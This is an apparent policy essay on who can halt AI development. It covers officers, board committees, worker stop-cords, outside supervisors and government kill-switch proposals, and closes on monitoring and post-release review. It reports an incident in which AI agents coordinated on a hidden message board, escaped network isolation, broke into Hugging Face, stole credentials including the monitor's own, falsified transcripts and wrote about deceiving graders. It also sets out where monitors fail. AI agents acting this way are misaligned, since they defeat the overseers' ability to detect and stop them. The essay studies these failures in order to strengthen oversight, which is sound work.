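A company that promises "oversight" of its models may mean any of four powers.

| Power | What its holder can do | If the holder does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give an opinion that the decision-maker may ignore | Work continues |
| Delay | Hold a step for a limited time | Work continues |
| Veto | Refuse a step that needs the holder's approval | The step does not begin |
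| Order a halt | End work that is already under way | Work continues |

A veto is the only stopping power that still protects people when its holder has been too busy to read the evidence, because the next step can't start without the holder's approval. For the same reason, it works only at a gate. Once reviewers have approved a six-week training run, a veto can't stop it in the third week, so somebody also needs the power to order a halt.

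Job titles don't show which of these powers a person has, so it is more useful to ask what the person sees, what they can stop, who can overrule them and who can dismiss them. A safety director who reads every test result and may refuse a release can in practice only advise if the chief executive can reverse the refusal the same afternoon and replace the director a month later. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every AI company to publish a "governance map" that names who holds each power, who can override it and which body must hear about the override. A company could draw one up in a week, and any blank spaces would show where no one has been assigned.

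### One accountable officer

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer. The 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy made this person responsible for carrying out the policy, handling staff reports of possible violations and telling the board about serious ones. The officer and the chief executive also decided together whether a model's test results and safeguards allowed work to proceed, which in principle let either refuse. Before going ahead, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, but didn't need consent from either body. The third version of the policy, from 2026, includes points at which the directors and trustees can veto big advances in capability.

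A single officer can act within the hour, knows the models well and can't later claim that someone else decided. NASA makes one official responsible for each key decision for much the same reason.

The weakness is the officer's position in the company. In 2024, Anthropic's role passed from one co-founder, Sam McCandlish, to another, Jared Kaplan, who was also the chief science officer. A co-founder has the standing to refuse a chief executive, but also owns part of the company and helps lead the research under review. An outsider hired for the job would have less of a stake and much less standing. A company can reduce both problems by letting only the board dismiss the officer, for written reasons, and by not tying the officer's pay to launches. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar rule for anyone who challenges a decision.

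### A committee of the board

OpenAI relies more on a committee. In September 2024 it made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board, with authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee's power grew in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed the terms of its corporate restructuring with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The committee can now require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the business. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the board of the business.

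Under Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review the decision, but most decisions are made before it needs to act.

Directors are freer than executives to refuse, because the chief executive can't simply dismiss them. But they have other jobs, they see mostly what management sends them, and they need time to arrange a meeting. If that delays a stop by 30 days, and capability doubles every 89 days, the model improves by another 26% in that time. The 2025 terms also mention halting a release, not a training run. To end a run, the committee would probably have to interpret its power to require safety measures broadly, or persuade the full board.

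A board with clear legal authority may still be unable to enforce its decisions. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, he was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him soon left the board. That dispute wasn't about stopping a particular model, so it is only indirect evidence. But a committee that halts an important model could face the same alliance of investors and staff, many of whom own shares. It needs outside support, such as a regulator or a court that will enforce its decision.

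### Any worker on the line

Toyota lets the people closest to the work stop it. A worker on its assembly line who notices a fault pulls the andon cord, and nobody may punish the worker for it. The pull usually calls a team leader first, while the line keeps moving to the end of that work cycle. If the leader can fix the fault by then, the line never stops. A mistaken pull therefore causes almost no disruption, which is a large part of why workers use the cord. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the cord as a way to stop the whole factory, which leaves out this first step.

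American rules for offshore drilling, in force since 2013, contain a more formal version called stop-work authority. Anyone on the platform may stop a job that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or serious environmental harm, and those told to stop must do so immediately. Only one designated person on the platform can decide that the danger has passed, and that person must put the decision to resume in writing.

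The right to stop work doesn't help if nobody recognizes the danger. On the Deepwater Horizon rig, the drilling contractor had told its workers that any of them could stop a job. On 20 April 2010 a pressure test on the well gave worrying readings, the crew found an innocent explanation, and work went on. The well blew out that night, killing eleven people. Engineers at an AI company could likewise explain away a strange log entry, so they need written examples of what should make them stop.

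An AI company could let any employee freeze one training run or cut one group of agents off from the network, without asking permission. A duty manager would then have a short time to investigate. Suppose 500 employees each freeze a run by mistake once every five years. That makes 100 false alarms a year, and if each stops a run for two hours, the company loses about eight days of computing time, spread over all its runs. With the 30-minute limit that OpenAI sets for checking security alerts, it would lose about two days. Both losses are much smaller than the six weeks by which Anthropic delayed its next model.

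Some employee concerns, such as a belief that the whole safety case is weak, don't justify a freeze. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel for these, with a representative who can argue on the employee's behalf so that the employee stays anonymous. She would require the channel to resolve concerns as well as record them.

| Holder | What they see | What they can stop | Who can overrule them | Who can dismiss them |
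|---|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | All test results and most daily work | Any step that needs their approval | The board, and often the chief executive | Usually the chief executive |
| Board committee | Reports from management | A release, and sometimes development | The full board | The full board or the owners |
| Any worker | Their own part of the work, in detail | One job, for a few hours | The person authorized to restart it | Their manager, unless a rule protects them |

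These three arrangements work best for stops of different lengths. A worker can freeze a job for a few hours, and the officer can extend that to days or weeks. After a serious incident, work should restart only with the committee's approval, not the chief executive's alone.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Everyone with these powers still works for the company or sits on its board. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and OpenAI promised the same. METR's study of Anthropic's internal data that autumn gives some idea of what outsiders can do with good access but no power to stop the work. The review may well have influenced Anthropic, which declared five days later that its threshold had been met. But METR couldn't pause a training run while the two argued, and Anthropic chose which evidence the public could see.

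According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic cites bank supervision as its model, but the plan leaves out most of what makes bank supervision work. A bank can't stop paying a supervisor who annoys it. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, in steps everyone knows in advance, and can ultimately take actions such as freezing a product or blocking a dividend. Embedded evaluators have access and perhaps the right to publish, which makes them closer to auditors.

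The comparison is a good one, but the history of banking is less reassuring than it sounds. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves point to Credit Suisse. The Swiss regulator worried about the bank for years and used many of its wide powers over it, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

### A supervisor who can stop things by contract

Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore turn the evaluators into supervisors. All participating companies would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would run it and employ the supervisors. A supervisor with a concern would take it to a named senior person at the company, then to the company's board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. One person, who doesn't report to the chief executive, would be able to stop three things:

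- a training run above a published amount of computing
- the release of a model above a published level of capability
- the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox

The arrangement needs no new law, because a company could write the power into the contract that gives evaluators access. Banking again offers a precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, the banks of New York belonged to a clearing house that examined members when rumours spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination.

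The list of three is too short because it would let a company use a new model inside a sandbox to design its successor, a use that Anthropic's 14-day wait covers. The compute trigger could also miss a model like GPT-5, which reportedly used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Adding internal deployment to the list and using warning levels as well as compute as triggers would fix most of these problems.

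A contract also binds a company only while the company remains a party to it. A company facing the loss of a year's work might pay the penalty for leaving, or move the project to a subsidiary that never signed. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit this and hope that investors, insurers and cloud providers will make supervision a condition of doing business. They also suggest that the power should take effect only once an agreed number of companies have signed, so that the first to sign doesn't put itself at a disadvantage. That may be necessary, but a few reluctant companies could then keep the scheme from starting.

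None of this exists yet, including the independent body. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, which companies might well buy if they adopted the paper's decision records. The case for a supervisor with the power to stop work doesn't depend on those products, but it relies on analogies with other industries. The authors acknowledge this, and also that no theory they cite shows the measures would work.

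### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government used an export law to force two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. Fable 5 was a public version of the company's powerful Mythos model, with extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking. On 12 June Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody.

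The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials credited a "trusted partner", which CNN identified as Amazon, and believed the method gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes this, saying the method consisted of asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws. It said this turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, and the government never published its side.

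Officials didn't publish the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends such letters about chip shipments to China, but it had never used one to cut off foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States, from a commercial AI model. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026), in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that the order raised legal doubts about whether export controls can regulate access to a model.

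Commerce let selected organizations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after it was cut off. In his letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had pledged to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Anthropic and the officials seem to have worked out the conditions for restarting access while the models were already offline.

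The order proved that a government can stop a model within hours. But it was a poor gate decision, because nobody outside had seen any criteria and the company had no clear way to appeal. It was also poorly targeted. If Fable's safeguards were too weak, American users could exploit them as easily as foreign ones, and if the danger was espionage, a jailbreak for fixing software flaws was an odd reason to act. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreign users. The order also did not restrict training, and Anthropic's American staff could legally have kept using both models.

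Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to partners the government had approved. OpenAI complied but objected that this should not become "the long-term default". A request was enough, probably because OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor.

### What governments can stop now

The European Commission has had a clearer power since 2 August 2026, when it gained the right to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and ask a company to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's court. But these measures concern models on the European market. According to one of the Act's recitals, the rules should not cover a model that a company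 uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Commission would therefore have trouble stopping an American company from training a model or using it for research.

The United States has no comparable law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord in which the companies promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, so it gives no official the power to stop a company's work.

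Representative Ted Lieu wants the federal government to have the power to stop AI models. In an essay on the need for an AI kill switch, he argues that Washington had to improvise in June with a trade rule that offered no middle course between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he writes. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which he introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users, stop a model from running or shut it down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps in response to a "covered incident", but they would have to be proportionate to the danger, and the Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include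 a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

The bill is better than the June order in several respects. It names the official who decides, describes the trigger and requires a report to Congress. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order under the bill, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force during that time, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

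But the Secretary could issue an order only after deciding that an incident *has occurred*, so the bill creates an emergency stop but no gate. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would cover the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it, because that attack began in an internal test of an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the test ended once the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. Removing the exclusion for any incident that reaches somebody else's computers would be much safer.

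In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the government power to act before an incident, and compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test large models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. By the end of November, Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block the start of training and internal use, which would cover the period when most of the 2026 break-ins took place.

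| Power | What it can stop | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission under the AI Act | Sale of a model in the EU | In force since August 2026 |
| US Commerce Department under export law | Access by foreign nationals | In force and used once in this way, but legally doubtful |
| White House accord | Nothing by order | Signed, voluntary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The running and use of a model, after an incident | In a House committee |
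| Amodei's June proposal | Release | Not law |
| Amodei's November proposal | Training and internal use | Not law |

None of the government powers in the table that are now in force was written to stop a dangerous training run, so for now stopping one depends on the companies.

### Reviewers who depend on the company

An outside reviewer learns most of what it knows from the company whose work it may have to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which the American regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft and two crashes killed 346 people. An AI company can shape what a reviewer learns even more, because it chooses the tests, runs the computers and employs most of the people who understand the model.

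More access helps supervisors, but somebody also has to notice when that access shrinks. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording and publishing every limit on what a supervisor may see, so that exceptions can't spread unnoticed to important information. At a gate, reviewers can go further by treating withheld information as missing evidence and putting the project on hold, which gives the company a reason to hand over the information quickly.

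Employees also need a direct route to the people who can stop the work. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 for urgent warnings. Any official could write a message, which went to all the top recipients at once, ahead of other traffic. In the system's first year, the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to under one. An AI company could send a serious warning to its officer, board committee and outside supervisor at the same time, so that no manager could hold it back.

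### Arbitrary and political stops

A government that can stop dangerous models can also use that power to punish a company. Just Security reports speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026. Anthropic was suing over that label when the Fable order arrived. Nobody has shown that the dispute and the order were connected, but officials made the suspicion hard to dismiss by keeping their reasons secret.

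Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the power in Lieu's bill is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to end an emergency. He also doubts that officials could act fast enough to stop a cyberattack. He is probably right about speed. An attack by software agents may be over in hours, so the company must be able to halt it without waiting for the government. A government order is more useful when the company refuses to stop or wants to restart too soon.

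Amodei acknowledges that the power could be abused politically, and would limit it to his four risks and protect against favouritism. In its statement on the June order, Anthropic similarly supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. The details of that process matter more than the principle. Under Lieu's bill, the Secretary who issued an order would also hear the first appeal, and the order would have no expiry date.

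Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, with a fast right of appeal. For example, an official acting alone might be able to stop a model for 72 hours. Keeping it offline for up to 14 days would need approval from a separate panel, and anything longer would need approval from a court. The official would have to show more evidence at every stage, and the order would lapse if nobody renewed it. A company would usually lose three days to a wrong decision, compared with the 19 that Anthropic lost. If a model had already broken into other systems, the panel could require proof of a repair before the order lapsed.

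Publishing the reasons for a stop would help outsiders judge whether it was sound or political. Officials can't always publish the details immediately, because people can learn how to use a jailbreak from a description of it. They could still publish the date, the kind of risk, the criterion the model failed and what the company must show before restarting, then release the rest after the company fixes the problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that supervisors record their decisions not to act. Otherwise, an official who wants to avoid criticism can do so by never stopping anyone, until something goes badly wrong.

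### Capture and the advantage of large firms

Reviewers can also become too friendly with the companies they review. Few people understand frontier models, and most of them have worked for a developer or might like to. A supervisor who hopes for a job at Anthropic next year has a reason to be lenient with the company now. Fixed terms, declared financial interests and a waiting period before anyone moves between a reviewing body and a developer all reduce the problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend each of these measures but don't claim that they would remove it. Governments have their own conflicts of interest, since they buy AI models and want their national companies to stay ahead of foreign ones.

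Thierer objects that companies will do the minimum a legal standard requires and stop competing on safety, which he calls "a sort of false baseline". This could happen if the law were a list of tests. It is less likely under a safety case, because the company has to argue that its own model is safe and a reviewer can reject the argument. Competition also seems to have achieved little without a legal minimum, since the median score for the frameworks of December 2025 was 18%.

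Some people suspect that big companies want strict rules because small ones can't afford them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Amodei's proposals would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance. The motive is impossible to check, but strict rules do burden small companies more, because a team that writes safety cases costs much the same whether the company has one model or ten. Shared supervisors and lighter rules for weaker models would reduce the cost, and Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the companies under review must not write the rules.

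Lieu's bill exempts small firms. It covers only systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop, and only if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A company that spent billions on a model but used it only for its own research might therefore be exempt, although the Secretary could change the definitions each year. A test based on computing and capability would be harder to avoid than one based on sales.

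The fines have the opposite problem. A company that only just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so the maximum fine of $20 million a day for defying an order would soon ruin it. A company with a hundred times the revenue would lose about 15% of its daily revenue and might decide that finishing a training run was worth the price. A fine set as a share of turnover, like the EU's, would affect both companies more evenly.

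## Watch the system between reviews

People with the power to halt a training run need to learn in time that something is wrong. Reviews may be a month apart, and a group of AI agents can do a lot of damage in an afternoon. For anything a monitor can detect, the review interval in the overshoot formula shrinks to hours or minutes. Monitoring doesn't make people respond faster, though. OpenAI's monitoring tools raised two alerts about its agents' behaviour in the two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Staff investigated both alerts, and the tests continued.

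### Four delays between an event and a stop

The time between the start of dangerous behaviour and its end has four parts, each with its own causes.

| Delay | Starts when | Ends when | How to shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | The behaviour begins | A tool or a person flags it | Monitor every run that uses tools |
| Recognition | Someone or something flags it | Staff understand what is happening | Give each kind of alert an owner, who also sees earlier alerts about the same system |
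| Decision | Staff understand it | Someone orders a halt | Write the rule in advance and let the person on duty give the order |
| Effective halt | Someone orders a halt | The last affected process ends | Keep a list of every running copy, and a command that stops them all |

Timestamps in an incident log are enough to measure the decision delay. The effective halt is harder to time because staff have to keep looking for running copies after they think they have stopped them all.

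The signal delay is the hardest to measure, since nobody knows when undetected behaviour began. Investigators can work out the delay from old logs after an incident. A company can also measure it beforehand by planting harmless test behaviour and timing the alert.

Recognition time should run until the first correct diagnosis. Otherwise, a team that closes an alert in 20 minutes with the wrong explanation appears to have responded quickly. Campos and colleagues' framework gives every risk an owner, a named person responsible for managing it. That person could also check whether the diagnosis was right.

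### What OpenAI noticed, and when

In spring and summer 2026, OpenAI trained and tested several models on computers that it had tried to isolate from the internet. One test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it without some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. Most of the attack came from an internal research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, so a gate before release would not have covered it.

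The dates up to the end of July come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a message for others on a shared internal service | OpenAI reports no sighting |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet against the rules | Around this time, an internal team saw messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
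| 27 June | They probed the research network during ExploitGym | A security tool raised an alert. Responders found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Their activity had crashed the shared service | After another alert, responders found that agents had taken control of the service. They shut it down and began repairs |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | |
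| 8 July | They reached the internet again and started a new message board | OpenAI's timeline lists no alert |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI's timeline lists no alert |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced a breach. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data |
| 19 July | They got further into OpenAI's own systems | A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37 |
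| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | | Staff reported every copy of the research model's family shut down, then found one more |

After the tests resumed, the signal delay was eleven and a half days, from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July to the alert on 19 July, six days after the breach ended.

But an internal OpenAI team had noticed both the messages and the internet access 54 days before anyone began stopping the tests on 19 July. The responders on 27 June also knew about the message board, yet OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July its existence was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. They repaired the service and let testing resume. The repair dealt with a security flaw but left in place models that had learned to work together against the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't fit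 neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, which may explain why nobody connected the sightings.

On 19 July, responders took five hours and 34 minutes to go from the alert to the first stops. OpenAI doesn't say when responders understood the alert, so the time they spent recognizing the problem can't be separated from the time they spent deciding what to do. During those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and one created an administrator account. Halting the work took much longer. Staff blocked new ExploitGym runs by the next day, but did not find the last copy of the research model's family until 29 July, ten days after the first stops.

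### What outsiders could check

OpenAI is the only source for most of this timeline. The company concedes in its report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company "missed and failed to act on" several of them.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day, 26 August. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which mostly covered 7 to 13 July and left out the company's response. The researchers also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. They could therefore describe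 what the agents did but could not confirm when OpenAI's staff understood it.

A UN panel of 40 experts published a brief on 21 September, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief relied on the companies' disclosures and METR's work, so it adds the panel's judgment but no independent evidence about the delays. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a passage that lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The panel made no recommendations and did not estimate the chance of a severe loss of control. But stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

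### OpenAI's new monitoring targets

Before the incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on frontier RL runs, and did not monitor some other work that involved tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) requires monitoring of all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol.

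The system's detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces concerning activity. The target doesn't limit how long the activity can go on before the system surfaces it, and OpenAI has not published how often the system misses it.

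OpenAI gives staff 30 minutes after a critical alert arrives to disprove it or pause the work. If staff had followed that rule on 19 July, they would have paused the test by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model's work takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the model. The share varies a lot between kinds of work. It would be higher if the investigators that use the most computing power read everything, so detectors that use less go first.

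The technical report claims that the new system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for, and the system could easily do worse on the next attack. The page would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they let the test continue after receiving an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

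### Automatic halts and early reviews

Some alerts should trigger a response without waiting for a person to decide. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices fall to a level set in advance. This way, nobody has to decide during a panic whether the fall is serious enough. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 during the day normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

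An automatic halt is appropriate when a computer can identify the triggering event without judging the model's intentions, and when a mistaken halt would do little damage compared with the harm it could prevent. Most security tests meet the second condition because the team can run them again the next day. A change in a model's behaviour over several weeks usually needs judgment, so it should bring the next gate review forward instead.

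| Alert | Response |
|---|---|
| A run contacts an internet address that is not on its approved list | Halt the run automatically |
| An agent uses a decoy password or gives itself administrator rights | Halt every run that can reach the same system |
| The monitor stops receiving logs | Halt automatically |
| Nobody answers a severe alert within the time limit | Halt automatically |
| A monitor finds signs of deception in one run | A person checks, and pauses the run if still unsure after 30 minutes |
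| Agents in separate runs exchange messages | Halt those runs and call an early review |
| Rule-breaking becomes more common during training | Call an early review |
| A similar alert returns after a repair | Call an early review |

OpenAI is adding decoys that alert staff when an agent touches them, and a tool to halt all runs of a given type at once. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when the people paged don't respond.

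Under these rules, the agents' return to the internet on 8 July would have triggered a halt three days before the breach if a monitor had detected it. An early review would also have been useful after 5 July. By then OpenAI had three separate sightings in less than six weeks. A review could have brought together the team from May, the responders from June and the leaders who were about to let testing resume.

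Trends during training are a particularly good reason for an early review. OpenAI later examined part of a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common over that period. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat overall, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. A monitor that only counted messages would have missed that rise.

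The halt also has to work when the agents have broken into the company's systems. On 19 July they obtained credentials for a security tool, and an intruder with the right access might turn such a tool off. The halt command should therefore run on separate machines that no agent can reach. It should freeze the affected runs without deleting them, because investigators will need the logs.

### How many alerts people can check

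METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. Suppose a company has 50,000 agent runs a day, and the model breaks out of its limits in five of them. The monitor catches 90% of those breakouts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs. A person needs 30 minutes to check each alert.

The company can also add an automated second check. In this example, it dismisses 95% of the false alerts, but also 10% of the real ones.

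| Per day | Monitor alone | With the second check |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 500 | 25 |
| Real cases that reach a person | 4.5 | About 4 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 14% |
| Staff time | 252 hours | 14.5 hours |
| Real cases missed | 0.5 | About 1 |

With the monitor alone, ten or eleven people would have to be checking alerts at all times, and more than 99% of the alerts would be false. Staff would soon expect each new alert to be false. The second check makes the work manageable but roughly doubles the number of real cases missed.

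Understaffing is harder to ignore if the company has to pause any run whose alert goes unchecked for 30 minutes. Five reviewers on duty around the clock can check 240 alerts a day. If the monitor alone produces 504, the company will have to pause about 265 runs, and it will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. Even with the second check, one reviewer is not enough. If alerts arrive at random, there is a 45% chance that another comes in while the reviewer is checking one.

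One incident can set off hundreds of alerts. If each of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board had triggered its own alert, checking them one by one would have taken 600 hours. Grouping the alerts by the service the agents were using could have reduced them to one case. A company can also monitor the riskiest tasks most closely. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI examined, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

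Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that monitoring a model's written reasoning offers little practical protection, because spotting a problem in one run is different from raising useful alerts across millions. This is partly right, since keeping false alerts to 25 a day across a million runs a day would mean wrongly flagging only one harmless run in 40,000 across the whole system. But this is a reason to use several stages of monitoring and automatic halts rather than to give up on monitoring.

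### What monitoring misses

*Slow growth in capability* can escape a monitor that looks for sudden changes. Suppose attempts to break the rules become 2% more common every week. An alarm that goes off when a week is 10% worse than the last will never go off, although the rate nearly triples in a year. An alarm set at 10% above the level at the last gate review would go off in the fifth week. But even this alarm covers only what the model does. A model used to fix ordinary software may become much better at attacking it without leaving any trace in the logs, so scheduled capability tests are still necessary.

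*Harm outside the developer's view* may show up first in someone else's records. Hugging Face announced its breach three days before OpenAI's alert. The companies connected the two incidents only when they compared notes and found that OpenAI's agents had held credentials Hugging Face had already replaced. Küsters adds that the incident probably falls outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules, which exempt testing before a model goes on the market. A developer can reduce the delay by publishing an emergency contact and promptly asking affected companies what they saw. If a model's weights have been published, there may be no logs to compare.

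*Behaviour the monitor can't interpret* is likely to become a bigger problem. In July, OpenAI's models wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated graders, which made the incident easier to reconstruct. Even so, METR's team at first mistook "PHASEONE", a term that appeared often on the message board, for a project stage, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They also had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

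The records may be wrong. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. A company should keep a separate log that agents can't change and check the other records against it. Detectors that inspect a model's internal activity depend less on what the model writes, but they may miss kinds of behaviour they weren't trained to find. If neither the monitor nor the staff can explain what a run with access to important systems is doing, the staff should treat the lack of an explanation as missing evidence and put the run on hold.

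## Decide which changes after release need a new review

Even with monitoring, a released model may need a new review, because reviewers approved one version of it, with particular permissions and users, and these soon change. A company can't hold a full review after every change. It also shouldn't let the engineer who made a change decide whether it needs review, because that engineer will usually think it too small to raise with anyone.

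### How an approval goes out of date

A developer's own updates are the easiest changes to catch, because somebody has to write and install them, but customers' changes are harder to see. A company may license a model as a chat assistant and later connect the model to its email, customer records and payment system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the European think tank CERRE, notes that a provider with many customers may be unable to monitor every use. Reviewers should therefore assume that customers will connect the model to whatever the interface allows, and restrict the interface if that worries them.

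Better software around a model can also make it much more capable without changing its weights. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo tools for searching, editing and testing code, and it fixed 12.5% of a collection of real software problems. The same model fixed 1.3% when it only received some relevant files and had to propose a fix.

Using more computing power when running a model can also improve its results. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown and colleagues, 2024) found that one open model solved 15.9% of a similar set of problems with a single attempt at each, and 56% at least once with 250 attempts. Extra attempts only help if someone can recognize the right answer, which a hacker can do by checking whether an attack gets in.

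Davidson and colleagues surveyed such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They estimated that most improved results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. Anthropic's early policy required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, so one good technique could reach that threshold without a training run. These figures come from older models. Newer models already have tools and long reasoning built in, so the same additions may help them less, and nobody knows how much the next technique will add.

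Suppose reviewers approve a release because the model completes 15 of 50 hacking exercises, or 30%, and they require stronger safeguards only at 40% or above. Six months later, a hobbyist publishes better software for running the model, and with it the model completes 23 exercises, or 46%. The approval no longer holds, but the developer's change log has no new entry. Approvals therefore need an expiry date, and before that date testers should retest the model with the best methods then publicly available.

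### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

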